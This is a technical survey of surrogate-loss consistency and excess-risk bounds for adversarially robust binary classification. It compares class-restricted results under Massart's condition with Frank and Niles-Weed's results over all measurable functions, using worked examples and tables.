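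We can now compare the two regrets at each input by dividing the robust regret by the smallest surrogate regret. For a robustly wrong hypothesis the ratio is 1/κ. For a sign-changing one it is t/((2t − 1)κ), which falls as t grows and is therefore largest at t = 1/2 + β:

(1/2 + β) / (2βκ) = (1 + 2β) / (4βκ).

Since β is at most 1/2, this is at least 1/κ, so it covers both kinds of hypothesis. Averaging over the inputs gives

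R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) + M_γ(H) ≤ ((1 + 2β) / (4βκ)) · [R_Φ̃(h) − R_Φ̃(H) + M_Φ̃(H)].

Zhong gets the same factor by modifying the error transformation. Sign-changing hypotheses no longer have robust regrets between 0 and 1/2 + β, so a straight line from the origin can replace T₁ on that range. The line has slope 4βκ/(1 + 2β), the reciprocal of the factor.

For one-hidden-layer networks, ΛB replaces B, so κ becomes min(ΛB, 1) or tanh(kΛB). The same derivation applies because it uses only the signs of h on the ball and the largest constant function in the class.

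The factor (1 + 2β)/(4βκ) cannot be made smaller. Suppose all the probability is on the origin, with η = 0.6 and B = 0.5, and the surrogate is the hinge loss. The zero function has robust and surrogate risks of 1. The constant function 0.5 is best for both losses, with a robust risk of 0.4 and a surrogate risk of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.9. The zero function's excess risks are therefore 0.6 and 0.1, and their ratio is 6, which equals the factor for β = 0.1 and κ = 0.5.

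Zhong's corollary covers only the hinge and sigmoid losses, but the same method works for the logistic loss. The best constant score is now ln(t/(1 − t)), or B if that is smaller. When B does not interfere, the smallest surrogate regret is

D(t) = 1 + t·log₂ t + (1 − t)·log₂(1 − t),

and the factor is (1/2 + β)/D(1/2 + β). Near t = 1/2 the function D grows with the square of the distance from 1/2, whereas the hinge and sigmoid regrets grow in proportion to it. As the noise approaches a coin toss, the logistic factor therefore increases like 1/β² instead of 1/β.

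The table shows the factors for the linear class. The last three columns use B = 0.5, and k = 1 for the sigmoid loss.

| β | Lowest probability of the more likely label | (1 + 2β)/(4β) | Hinge | Sigmoid | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 3 | 6 | 6.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 25.5 | 51 | 55.2 | about 1,770 |

### What the factor is worth

In ordinary classification, Zhong obtains the factors 1/min(B, 1) for the hinge loss and 1/tanh(kB) for the sigmoid loss over the same linear class, with no condition on the noise. Adding the attacker thus multiplies each factor by (1 + 2β)/(4β), which equals 1 when the labels are noise-free.

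Massart's condition also plays different roles with and without an attacker. Without one, the logistic loss has a square-root bound for every distribution, and the condition improves it to a linear bound. Under attack, the bound does not fall below 1/2 until the condition is imposed. Frank also finds that, when the comparison is with all measurable functions, the condition yields linear bounds even for some convex losses, and extends the result to adversarial risks.

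A small β helps only when training comes very close to the optimum. Suppose the bracket on the right, excess surrogate risk plus gap, equals 0.01. With the hinge loss and B = 0.5, the guarantee under Massart's condition is 0.06 for β = 0.1 and 0.51 for β = 0.01. The bound for all distributions is also 0.51. Massart's condition improves on that bound only when the bracket is below 2βκ.

Within that range, the bound can be much tighter than the plain inequality R_γ(h) ≤ R_Φ̃(h). In the example at the origin, the constant function 0.4 has a surrogate risk of 0.92, so the plain inequality limits its robust risk to 0.92. Its excess surrogate risk is 0.02, so the factor of 6 limits its excess robust risk to 0.12. Since the best robust risk is 0.4, the function's robust risk is at most 0.52, compared with a true value of 0.4.

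With noise-free labels and B ≥ 1, the hinge bound adds nothing to the plain inequality, because the factor is 1 and the lowest conditional risks are zero for both losses. Zhong's simulation with the classifier −5x, which includes the hinge, sigmoid and ρ-margin losses, uses noise-free labels, so it does not test how the guarantee weakens as β shrinks.

Real data may contain a few ambiguous inputs, and Massart's condition then fails for any useful β, but the bound weakens only slightly. The robust regret at each input that violates the condition is at most 1/2 + β, so if a fraction p of the inputs violates it, they add at most p(1/2 + β) to the right-hand side. With β = 0.1 and 5 per cent of inputs ambiguous, they add at most 0.03.

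### The repair needs a bias

Without a bias, κ is zero and the factor is infinite. We could restore a finite factor for the ρ-margin loss by keeping the data away from the ball of radius γ around the origin, but that is not enough for the hinge loss.

Take x = 0.4 on the line, with γ = 0.1 and η = 0.6, and let H contain the functions h(x) = wx. For w > 0, the worst-case margins are 0.3w for the label +1 and −0.5w for the label −1. As long as neither loss reaches zero, the conditional hinge risk is

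0.6(1 − 0.3w) + 0.4(1 + 0.5w) = 1 + 0.02w.

Larger weights and negative weights also give a hinge risk above 1, so the zero function is the exact minimiser. Its robust risk is 1, while every positive w has a robust risk of 0.4. Minimising the hinge loss therefore leaves an excess robust risk of 0.6, even though the distribution satisfies Massart's condition with β = 0.1.

The slope causes the problem. The attacker lowers the score when the label is +1 and raises it when the label is −1, so a sloping function pays a penalty of γ‖w‖_q in expected hinge loss whichever label is more likely. The benefit of predicting the more likely label is at most (2t − 1)‖w‖_q‖x‖_p. Any nonzero weight is therefore worthwhile only if

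(2t − 1)‖x‖_p > γ.

At x = 0.4, this requires t > 0.625. A constant function avoids the penalty, so the bias limit B appears in the factor. The ρ-margin loss has no such threshold because its cap removes the penalty on the less likely label. At the same input, its factor is about 3.3 when W = ρ = 1.

### The gaps remain

Zhong's corollary states the result for distributions whose surrogate gap is at most some ε:

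R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) ≤ ((1 + 2β) / (4βκ)) · [R_Φ̃(h) − R_Φ̃(H) + ε].

When the excess surrogate risk goes to zero, the term (1 + 2β)ε/(4βκ) remains on the right-hand side of the bound. A larger β shrinks this term but does not remove it. Massart's condition alone does not give consistency, because it limits the label noise at each input but not how much the risk increases when one hypothesis is used for all inputs.

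## The case for judging a loss against all measurable functions

The gap terms disappear if we compare each risk with its minimum over all measurable functions and analyse the data after the attacker has perturbed them. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) chose this comparison in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* and considered it premature to study restricted classes under attack. In ordinary classification, calibration and consistency are equivalent because a function that can take any value at each input can minimise the risk one input at a time. A restricted class may not allow this, even without an attacker. The only work they knew of on that problem was Long and Servedio's, which covers only data that the class can classify without error.

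Comparing with all measurable functions also separates the effect of the loss from that of the model. If a learner free to use any function can minimise a surrogate and still make avoidable errors, the surrogate is the cause. The results contain no W, B or Λ and do not require inputs to lie in the unit ball. Natalie Frank, who had worked with Awasthi on the calibration study, later developed this approach, partly with Jonathan Niles-Weed.

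A loss is called adversarially consistent if, for every distribution, any sequence of functions that drives the supremum-based risk to its minimum over all measurable functions also drives the robust risk to its minimum.

Meunier and colleagues also objected to Bao, Awasthi and their colleagues counting a score of zero as an error for both labels. Under this convention, the zero-function counterexample to convex losses works even without an attacker. The hinge and logistic losses would be inconsistent in ordinary classification, where the standard theory proves them consistent. Meunier and colleagues therefore let a score of zero predict +1. The objection is sound for ordinary classification but makes little difference under attack, because the gently sloping functions of the previous section are counterexamples to convex losses under either convention.

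### A test at one label probability

For a margin loss Φ, let

C*(η) = inf over all scores s of [η·Φ(s) + (1 − η)·Φ(−s)].

This is the lowest conditional surrogate risk at an input whose label is +1 with probability η. Suppose that Φ is continuous, non-negative and non-increasing, and that it tends to 0 as the margin grows. In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed proved that Φ is adversarially consistent if and only if

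C*(1/2) < Φ(0).

A score of zero gives a loss of Φ(0) whichever label is true. The condition therefore requires some other score to have a strictly lower expected loss than Φ(0) when the labels are equally likely.

| Loss | C*(1/2) | Φ(0) | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ-margin | 1/2 | 1 | yes |
| Shifted sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(t − τ)), with τ = 1 | 1/2 | 0.73 | yes |
| The same loss without the shift (τ = 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | no |
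| Hinge | 1 | 1 | no |
| Logistic | 1 | 1 | no |

With the ρ-margin loss, a score of ρ gives a loss of 0 for one label and 1 for the other, an average of 1/2. With the shifted sigmoid loss, a very large score gives an average close to 1/2, while a score of zero gives 1/(1 + e^(−τ)), which exceeds 1/2 for every τ > 0. With the hinge and logistic losses, as with every convex loss, no score gives a lower average than a score of zero.

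To see why the condition is necessary, let both labels be equally likely and let the inputs for each label be uniform on the same ball of radius γ/2. The attacker can then move any input to any other. Let f_n equal 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. For either label the attacker can force a margin of −1/n, so the surrogate risk is Φ(−1/n), which tends to Φ(0). If C*(1/2) = Φ(0), this limit is the lowest possible surrogate risk. But the robust risk of f_n is 1 for every n, while a constant function achieves 1/2.

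This sequence converges to the zero function, which minimises both risks if a score of zero counts as a prediction of one of the labels. The failure would therefore not show up in an analysis of exact minimisers alone, so Frank and Niles-Weed work with sequences.

The counterexample depends on scores that shrink towards zero. When C*(1/2) < Φ(0), the conditional regret of scores near zero stays above a positive constant for every label probability η. With the ρ-margin loss, for example, any score between −ρ/2 and ρ/2 has a conditional regret of at least 1/4. A sequence of functions that approaches the lowest surrogate risk can therefore take such scores only on a vanishing share of the optimally attacked data.

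Meunier and colleagues had already found almost the same condition for calibration. They conjectured that shifted versions of the sigmoid and ramp losses are also consistent, but could prove only that a sequence minimising the surrogate also minimises the ordinary error on optimally attacked data. This result is weaker than consistency because some other attack might do more damage to the functions in the sequence. Frank and Niles-Weed's theorem confirms the conjecture, but it assumes that the learner can use any measurable function, so it does not by itself determine which losses work in a restricted class.

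### Replacing the data by attacked data

Under attack, the best score at one input depends on nearby inputs, because their perturbation balls overlap. A minimax theorem removes this dependence by letting the attacker choose first. The attacker chooses a new distribution by moving each example by at most γ and keeping its label. Examples at the same input may be moved to different points.

Fix a function f and an attack. The supremum-based loss of f at x is at least the value of Φ at the point to which the attack moves x. The supremum-based risk of f is therefore at least its ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data. Since this holds for every f and every attack, the lowest supremum-based risk is at least the lowest ordinary surrogate risk on any attacked data. According to the minimax theorem, the strongest attack makes the two equal:

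R_Φ̃(all) = max over attacks of E[C*(η*(x'))],

where x' is an attacked input and η*(x') is the probability that its label is +1. Pydi and Jog proved the corresponding theorem for the robust zero-one loss in 2021, and Frank and Niles-Weed (2024), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, proved it for a very general class of surrogates. The right-hand side is an ordinary classification problem, in which the best score at each point depends only on η* there.

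Frank works out the optimal attack for two Gaussian distributions. Suppose the labels are equally likely, inputs labelled +1 have mean 0.5, inputs labelled −1 have mean −0.5, both have standard deviation 1, and γ = 0.25. The best attack moves every +1 input left by 0.25 and every −1 input right by 0.25, so the means become 0.25 and −0.25. No classifier has an error below 0.401 on the attacked data. The classifier that predicts +1 for positive inputs has a robust risk equal to this bound on the original data, so it is optimal.

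The minimizability gap disappears when we average the best conditional risks over the attacked data instead of the original data. Meunier and colleagues note that the best conditional risk at a single input is the same with and without an attacker, because a function can be constant over the whole ball around that input. Over the original Gaussian data, the best conditional robust risks therefore average 0.309, the lowest error possible without an attacker. The lowest robust risk is 0.401, so the gap is 0.093 even though every function is available. Over the attacked data, the best conditional risks average 0.401, which equals the lowest robust risk.

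The consistency proof uses two properties of any sequence of functions that drives the supremum-based risk to its minimum. In the limit, such a sequence minimises the ordinary surrogate risk on the optimally attacked data, and no other attack raises its surrogate loss further. If both properties also hold with the zero-one loss in place of the surrogate Φ, the sequence minimises the robust risk.

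Minimising the ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data also minimises the ordinary error there, because C*(1/2) < Φ(0) implies consistency in ordinary classification. The property about other attacks is harder to transfer to the zero-one loss, because that loss jumps at zero. Moving an example's score from 1/n to −1/n hardly changes Φ but can turn a correct prediction into an error. The criterion rules this out because it ensures that scores near zero are rare on the attacked data.

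### Convex losses on particular distributions

A convex loss may still be consistent for a given distribution, depending on the classifiers with the lowest robust risk. Two such classifiers are equivalent if every classifier that predicts +1 wherever both do, and only where at least one does, also has the lowest robust risk. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* proves that, for a distribution with a density, a convex loss that is consistent in ordinary classification is consistent under attack exactly when all the classifiers with the lowest robust risk are equivalent.

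For two Gaussians with equal variance, *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that this happens when γ is less than half the distance between the means, which is 0.5 in our example. For larger γ, predicting +1 everywhere and predicting −1 everywhere are both optimal, but a threshold at zero is not.

### Rates

Consistency is again only a limit, so Frank derived bounds for functions that have not reached it. Suppose that on some optimally attacked version of the data

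|η*(x') − 1/2| ≥ α almost everywhere,

for some α between 0 and 1/2, and that C*(1/2 − α) < Φ(0). The optimal attack here is one that maximises the surrogate's side of the minimax equation. Frank proves that any such attack is also optimal for the robust zero-one loss. Then every measurable f satisfies

R_γ(f) − R_γ(all) ≤ ((3 + √5)/2) · (1/D) · [R_Φ̃(f) − R_Φ̃(all)], with D = Φ(0) − C*(1/2 − α).

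The constant (3 + √5)/2 is about 2.62. If Φ is adversarially consistent, we can set α = 0, which places no restriction on the distribution. A convex loss has D = 0 at α = 0, so α must be positive. The table gives the full factor for several losses.

| Loss | Every distribution (α = 0) | α = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ-margin | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Hinge | none | 5.2 |
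| Logistic | none | 13.9 |

A loss that barely passes the test has a weak guarantee. For example, reducing the shift of the sigmoid loss from 1 to 0.1 raises the factor in its bound for all distributions from 11.3 to about 105.

The constant comes from a division into cases. Consider an example with label +1 that the optimal attack has moved to x'. If no other perturbation turns a correct prediction at x' into an error, the ordinary bound on the attacked data applies, with factor 1/D. Otherwise f is positive at x', but the attacker could have reached a point where f is zero or negative. Frank splits this case at a score β:

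- If f(x') ≥ β, choosing the more damaging point would raise the surrogate loss by at least Φ(0) − Φ(β).
- If f(x') < β, the conditional surrogate regret at x' is at least Φ(β) − C*(1/2 − α).

The two amounts sum to D, so we can write them as tD and (1 − t)D. For a large score, the factor is 1/(tD). For a small score, it is (1 + 1/(1 − t))/D, because the same regret must bound both the additional error and any ordinary error at x'. The two factors are equal at t = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38, which gives the constant in the theorem.

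This method is general but loose. For the ρ-margin loss, the direct proof by Frank and Niles-Weed gives a factor of 1 instead of 5.2.

Frank gives an example of bounded noise after attack, in which inputs are spread uniformly over two intervals, from −1 − δ to −δ and from δ to 1 + δ. The label is +1 with probability 1/4 on the left and 3/4 on the right. If γ ≤ δ, the attacker cannot push any input past the midpoint, and an optimal attack leaves the data unchanged. The bound therefore holds with α = 1/4, even for the hinge and logistic losses. In general, the condition applies to the attacked data, and Massart's condition on the original data does not guarantee it.

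When the lowest robust risk is zero, Frank obtains a bound with the factor 1/Φ(0) for every loss with Φ(0) > 0. The lowest surrogate risk is then also zero, so for the hinge and logistic losses the bound becomes R_γ(f) ≤ R_Φ̃(f). Meunier and colleagues had already proved consistency in this case for losses that are calibrated in ordinary classification. For restricted classes, Awasthi and colleagues needed a further assumption.

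### A bound for convex losses without bounded noise

In the Gaussian example, η* passes continuously through 1/2, so no positive α works. Frank's last theorem covers such distributions, provided that the optimal classifiers are all equivalent and C*(1/2) = Φ(0), as for every convex loss. The bound depends on how much of the attacked data has a label close to a coin toss. Let H*(z) be the smallest concave function that is never below the probability that |η*(x') − 1/2| ≤ z. Let

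Ψ(θ) = Φ(0) − C*((1 + θ)/2),

which is the transformation from Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe's bound for ordinary classification. If f has excess surrogate risk s, set u = Ψ⁻¹(s/6). For small s,

R_γ(f) − R_γ(all) ≤ 6u + 6·√(−2e·H*(u)·ln(2H*(u))).

Once H*(u) exceeds 1/(2e), or about 0.18, the square root is replaced by 1 and the bound is trivial.

For the hinge loss, Ψ(θ) = θ and u is simply s/6. With the Gaussians above, H*(u) is at most about 6.2u. The bound then gives these values:

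| Excess hinge risk | Bound on the excess robust risk |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | above 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.41 |
| 0.000001 | 0.05 |

The right-hand side tends to zero, so the theorem gives a rate where bounds for all distributions cannot. But the right-hand side falls below 1 only when the excess hinge risk is under about 0.0008, so the bound is of little use for judging a trained classifier. Frank attributes part of the constant 6 to the method of proof and leaves open whether the bound is close to optimal. The bound also worsens as γ approaches half the distance between the means. At γ = 0.45, the limit on H*(u) rises from 6.2u to about 32u.

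### How these bounds compare with H-consistency bounds

Frank names two earlier results as the most similar to the paper's own. Li and Telgarsky bounded the robust error for convex losses when the learner can choose the decision threshold after training, instead of fixing it at zero. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved an H-consistency bound for a modified ρ-margin loss. Frank describes surrogate risk bounds as a central tool for deriving H-consistency bounds, and leaves open whether the new surrogate risk bounds could improve the H-consistency bounds for adversarial losses.

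Frank also presents the new bounds as the first for the risks most common in adversarial training. That claim needs qualification because Zhong bounds the hinge and sigmoid losses under Massart's condition, although those bounds include gap terms.

In the example with two intervals, the class-restricted method gives the better constant. The derivation of Zhong's hinge factor carries over to the class of all measurable functions, as it did to networks, with κ = 1, and the factor is 1.5 for β = 1/4. Both minimizability gaps are zero because the attacker cannot raise the lowest risk of either loss. The excess robust risk is therefore at most 1.5 times the excess hinge risk, compared with 5.2 times under Frank's theorem. In the example with two Gaussians, Massart's condition fails, the gaps are positive, and only Frank's approach gives a bound that tends to zero.

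However, bounds like Frank's can be loose for a learner restricted to H. In the earlier two-point example without an attacker, the hinge risk of −x is 0.5 above the minimum over all functions, so the bound for zero risk allows an error of up to 0.5, although the actual error of −x is zero.

### Consistency does not rank classifiers

A lower worst-case surrogate risk does not always mean a lower robust error, and this limitation applies to both restricted and unrestricted comparisons. In later work, *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) proved that the two quantities rank every pair of classifiers the same way, for every finite data set and every attack budget, only if the loss is a positive multiple of the zero-one loss plus a constant that may depend on the label. The budget limits how far the attacker can move the data, and one version limits each perturbation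 separately, as here.

No continuous surrogate has this form, so even the ρ-margin loss can rank two classifiers wrongly. Suppose one classifier is robustly correct on every example, with a worst-case margin of 0.01ρ each time. Its surrogate risk is 0.99 and its robust risk is 0. A second classifier has a worst-case margin of at least ρ on 10 per cent of the examples and fails on the rest, so its surrogate and robust risks are both 0.90. Both classifiers satisfy the ρ-margin bound with factor 1, which limits their robust risks to at most 0.99 and 0.90 respectively.

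Le and colleagues also found such reversals among trained neural networks on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark. Under their attacks, cross-entropy, the multiclass form of the logistic loss, ranked some pairs of networks in the opposite order from classification error.

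## How restricting the class changes which losses work

In 2021 Awasthi and colleagues proved that, without assumptions on the data, no continuous surrogate is consistent for the robust zero-one loss over linear functions with weights of length 1. Two years later, Frank and Niles-Weed proved in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* that the ρ-margin loss, which is continuous, is consistent over all measurable functions for every distribution. The results differ because fixing the length of the weights fixes the scale of the scores, not because linear functions can draw few decision boundaries.

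### The impossibility theorem

The class in the negative theorem contains the functions h(x) = w·x with ‖w‖₂ = 1 and no bias. Awasthi and colleagues prove the theorem for continuous margin losses Φ evaluated at the unaltered input. The theorem extends to supremum-based losses, which on this class are Φ shifted right by γ.

The proof uses inputs distributed uniformly on the unit circle. In the version that was also simulated, γ = cos 45°, or about 0.71. The label is always +1 in the first and fourth quadrants, always −1 in the third, and −1 with probability 3/4 in the second.

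Let t be the angle of w. The classifier withstands the attack only on inputs in the two arcs within 45° of w or −w. These arcs make up half the circle, so the robust risk is at least 0.5. Only t = 45° reaches 0.5, because both arcs then lie where the labels are certain. A learner that ignored the attacker would choose t = 0°, which is wrong only on the noisy labels. In the simulation, the hinge and logistic losses and calibrated versions of the ramp and sigmoid losses all gave angles of 7° to 8°, with a robust risk of about 0.526.

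The general proof replaces the 90° with an angle σ and sets γ = cos(σ/2), which puts the robust optimum at t = σ/2. At that angle, the derivative of the surrogate risk is proportional to Φ(−γ) − Φ(γ), so a consistent loss must have Φ(γ) = Φ(−γ). Varying σ gives this equation for every γ between 0 and 1, so Φ must be an even function. But an even loss has the same value whether a prediction is right or wrong, so if the label is +1 on the upper half of the circle and −1 on the lower half, every w has the same surrogate risk.

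This argument has a gap. Consistency concerns one fixed γ, but the proof changes γ along with the distribution. At a single γ, the proof yields only one equation, which the supremum-based ρ-margin loss satisfies because the attack lowers margins of γ and −γ to 0 and −2γ, and the loss is 1 at both.

That loss even succeeds in the simulated example, for every value of ρ. The classifier is robust on two arcs, and the loss is below 1 only at points on them where the label is right. Rotating w moves the arcs but doesn't change how much the loss can fall on them. All the labels on the arcs are right only at t = 45°, so the loss is smallest there.

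The conclusion still holds for non-increasing losses at every γ between 0 and 1, but showing this takes a different example. Let γ = 0.5, and place two inputs with label +1 on the unit circle at 59° and −59°, each with probability 1/2. To be robust at an input, w must lie within 60° of it. Only directions within 1° of the horizontal axis are robust at both inputs, and their worst-case margins add up to at most 0.03, so with ρ = 0.1 their surrogate risk is at least 0.85. Pointing w at the first input gives a loss of 0 there and 1 at the other, for a surrogate risk of 0.5. Minimising the surrogate therefore gives a robust risk of 1/2, even though 0 is achievable.

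With a smaller ρ, the loss would work on this example, but it would fail again if the inputs were moved closer to ±60°. Any other continuous, non-increasing Φ with Φ(1 − γ) < Φ(0) can be made to fail by also giving the first input a probability close to 1. If Φ(1 − γ) = Φ(0), a single input of length 1 is enough, because a worst-case margin just below zero then adds almost nothing to the loss.

### A bound without gap terms

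The positive result rests on an elementary argument that also works for some restricted classes. It starts from the plain upper bound R_γ(h) ≤ R_Φ̃(h). Subtracting the lowest robust risk from both sides and rearranging gives

R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) ≤ [R_Φ̃(h) − R_Φ̃(H)] + [R_Φ̃(H) − R_γ(H)].

The second bracket is the lowest surrogate risk in the class minus the lowest robust risk. It doesn't depend on h and is never negative. If it is zero, the excess robust risk is at most the excess surrogate risk, with no gap terms.

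Over all measurable functions, the difference between the lowest surrogate risk and the lowest robust risk is zero. For any f, let g equal ρ where f is positive and −ρ elsewhere. Wherever f is robustly correct, g has a worst-case margin of ρ and a loss of 0. On all other examples its loss is at most 1. The surrogate risk of g is therefore no higher than the robust risk of f. Since this holds for every f, the two lowest risks are equal.

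Meunier and colleagues had used the same technique for losses that tend to 1 at large negative margins and to 0 at large positive ones. Their result covers the unshifted sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^t), which is not consistent. The consistency argument requires a loss to bound the robust loss from above and to have the same lowest risk. The unshifted sigmoid has the same lowest risk, but it is not an upper bound because it is only 1/2 at a margin of zero.

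A smaller class may not contain g, but rescaling can take its place. Suppose H is closed under scaling and its members are continuous. We can multiply any h in H by a growing constant c.

- If h is robustly correct on an example, its worst-case margin there is some m > 0. Continuity matters here, because a continuous function attains its lowest value on the attacker's closed ball. The loss of c·h on this example is 0 once c reaches ρ/m.
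- If h is not robustly correct, the worst-case margin of c·h is still zero or negative, and the loss stays at 1.

On every example, the surrogate loss of c·h thus falls to the robust loss of h. Both lie between 0 and 1, so their averages converge as well. The lowest surrogate risk in H is therefore no higher than the lowest robust risk, the second bracket is zero, and

R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) ≤ R_Φ̃(h) − R_Φ̃(H)

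for every h in H, every distribution and every ρ. This covers linear functions with unlimited weights, with or without a bias. It also covers ReLU networks of any depth whose output weights are unlimited, even if their hidden weights are not.

Dividing a linear function w·x by ‖w‖ changes none of its predictions. Apart from the zero function, which is never robust, the class of unit-norm linear functions and the class of all linear functions therefore contain the same classifiers, with the same robust risks. Yet the two theorems show that no continuous, non-increasing surrogate is consistent on the unit-norm class, while the ρ-margin loss is consistent on the larger class. In the example with inputs at ±59°, multiplying the horizontal w by 7, which only the larger class allows, brings both losses to zero.

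The nearest published argument, in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), combines an upper bound with rescaling to get a bound without gap terms for classifiers that may abstain. It applies only to data that some member of the class handles without error. The same restriction applies to Long and Servedio's proof for L_CS and to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), which uses closure under scaling to prove consistency for systems that can pass an input to one of several experts. With a loss that keeps growing as errors get worse, such as L_CS or the hinge, rescaling raises the loss on every misclassified example. The ρ-margin loss never exceeds 1, so the argument works for noisy data too.

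### What a limit on the weights does

The rescaling step is no longer available when the weights are bounded. Suppose the input is 0.2 with label +1 with probability 0.6, and −0.2 with label −1 with probability 0.4. Let γ = 0.1 and let H be the linear class with W = B = 1. The function h(x) = x has a worst-case margin of 0.1 at both inputs, so its robust risk is 0.

With ρ = 1, its surrogate risk is 0.9. The constant function 1 has a loss of 0 on the first input and 1 on the second, so its surrogate risk is 0.4, the lowest in the class. Any function that is robust at both inputs has a surrogate risk of at least 0.88, because the two worst-case margins for w ≥ 0 are 0.1w + b and 0.1w − b, which add up to at most 0.2, and for negative w they can't both be positive. Every minimiser predicts +1 at every point that the attacker can reach from either input, so it misclassifies the less likely input.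 Training could minimise the surrogate perfectly and still leave an excess robust risk of 0.4.

The outcome depends on ρ, as the table shows.

| ρ | Lowest surrogate risk | A minimiser | Its robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.27 | x + 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | x | 0 |

The change occurs at ρ = 0.2, the largest possible sum of the two margins. Below that value, every minimiser is robust. Raising W to 10 while keeping ρ = 1 has the same effect, because the function 10x then has zero surrogate loss at both inputs.

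For a known distribution, a small enough ρ may therefore solve the problem, though it makes optimisation harder. But no single ρ works for every distribution. If the inputs are moved to γ + ε and −(γ + ε), the two worst-case margins add up to at most 2εW. For any fixed ρ, when ε is small enough, giving up robustness at one input results in a lower loss than being barely robust at both.

This extends the 2021 theorem to the bounded classes of the earlier sections. Let Φ be any continuous, non-increasing loss with Φ(B) < Φ(0). Every function that is robust at both inputs has surrogate risk at least Φ(2εW), which approaches Φ(0) as ε shrinks. The constant function B has risk pΦ(B) + (1 − p)Φ(−B), where p is the probability of the input labelled +1. This is below Φ(0) when p is close enough to 1, so minimising the surrogate risk gives up robustness at the other input. If Φ(B) = Φ(0), a single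 input at the origin with label +1 is enough to show that the loss fails, because the constant functions −1/n approach the lowest surrogate risk but all misclassify that input.

The same argument applies to one-hidden-layer networks, with W replaced by ΛW, the bound on the slope, and B replaced by ΛB, the highest constant score. According to Frank and Niles-Weed, concurrent work by Mao, Mohri and Zhong shows that the ρ-margin loss is H-consistent "for typical function classes". When the weights are bounded, this can be true only with gap terms or an assumption about the data.

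### Losses that work only without the restriction

Shifting the loss can have an even more drastic effect. The ρ-margin loss shifted right by τ is 1 up to a margin of τ and reaches 0 at τ + ρ. Like the unshifted loss, it meets Frank and Niles-Weed's criterion for all measurable functions. It is also consistent on any scale-closed class of continuous functions, by the rescaling argument.

In the linear class with W = B = 1, however, no score on the unit ball exceeds 2. With τ = 2, the surrogate loss is 1 for every function and every example, so every function in the class minimises it, including −x, which misclassifies both inputs in the last example.

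The corrected theorem of Bao and colleagues limits the shift β for this reason. Their shifted ramp loss is 1 for margins up to β − 1. A unit-norm linear function can be robust at any input longer than γ, but its score there is at most the input's length. If β exceeded 1 + γ, the loss would stay at 1 for every such function at inputs with lengths between γ and β − 1.

A loss that works for the class of all functions may fail in a smaller class, even if scores in that class are unbounded. Take the functions h(x) = wx on the real line, with no limit on w, and let γ = 0.1. An input at 1 has label +1 and probability 0.45, and an input at 0.2 has label −1 and probability 0.55. If w is negative, h is robustly correct only at 0.2, so its robust risk is 0.45, the lowest in the class. If w is positive, h is robustly correct only at 1, so its robust risk is 0.55.

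The surrogate is the shifted sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^(t − τ)) with τ = 0.1, which also meets the criterion for all functions. The surrogate risk is above 0.45 for every negative w, whereas at w = 2.65 it is 0.432, close to the lowest possible. The minimiser is therefore positive and has an excess robust risk of 0.1. Its worst-case margin at 0.2 is only about −0.8, where the sigmoid loss is 0.71. The ρ-margin loss has its maximum value of 1 at that margin, so its minimisers are negative.

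Frank and Niles-Weed's criterion therefore does not determine which losses work in restricted classes, even scale-closed ones. The rescaling argument applies to continuous, non-increasing losses that equal a positive constant for all margins up to zero and tend to 0 as the margin grows. The shifted sigmoid is not constant for negative margins, because it keeps rising as the margin becomes more negative. An unrestricted learner avoids the conflict in this example by giving each input its own large score.

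### What stays the same

Convex losses fail in both settings. Closure under scaling makes the ρ-margin loss work but is a problem for convex losses, because scaling down any function in the class that changes sign produces the nearly flat functions that made them fail earlier.

Meunier and colleagues give conditions under which their negative calibration results carry over to a restricted class. The class must contain all constant functions. For some input, it must also contain a sequence of functions that converge to zero throughout the attacker's ball around that input and take both signs there. Linear functions with unbounded weights and biases satisfy both conditions. A class containing only constant functions does not satisfy the second, but an attacker cannot change the output of a constant function.

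A fixed norm rules out such flat functions, but Bao and colleagues showed that convex losses still fail on unit-norm linear functions. The classes on which convex losses work are too simple to be of much use.

All these failures concern the worst distribution. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) describes a case in which linear classifiers and ordinary surrogates work well together. Suppose the inputs for the two labels follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means and the same variance in every direction. If the Euclidean length of w is fixed and the bias is zero, the worst-case margin has the same Gaussian distribution for both labels, and the direction of w affects only its mean. A higher mean lowers both the robust risk and the expected value of any strictly decreasing loss, so the same direction minimizes both. Minimizing the logistic or exponential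 loss therefore finds this direction, even though both losses are convex.

### Which data a bounded class can handle

No continuous, non-increasing loss works for every distribution when the weights are limited, so the useful question is which distributions a given class and ρ work for. We can partly answer this from the second bracket in the earlier inequality.

Let h* be a function in H with the lowest robust risk. Its surrogate loss differs from its robust loss only on examples where it is robustly correct with a worst-case margin below ρ. Let κ be the probability of such an example. The lowest surrogate risk in the class is then at most R_γ(h*) + κ, which gives

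R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) ≤ [R_Φ̃(h) − R_Φ̃(H)] + κ.

If 2 per cent of examples fall in this range, minimising the surrogate exactly leaves an excess robust risk of at most 0.02. The labels may be noisy, and errors of h* do not count towards κ. By contrast, the consistency theorems of Awasthi and colleagues require a robust risk of zero. For margin losses evaluated at the unaltered input, they do allow the best surrogate risk in the class to exceed the unrestricted minimum by a small amount, but the guarantee weakens as that amount grows.

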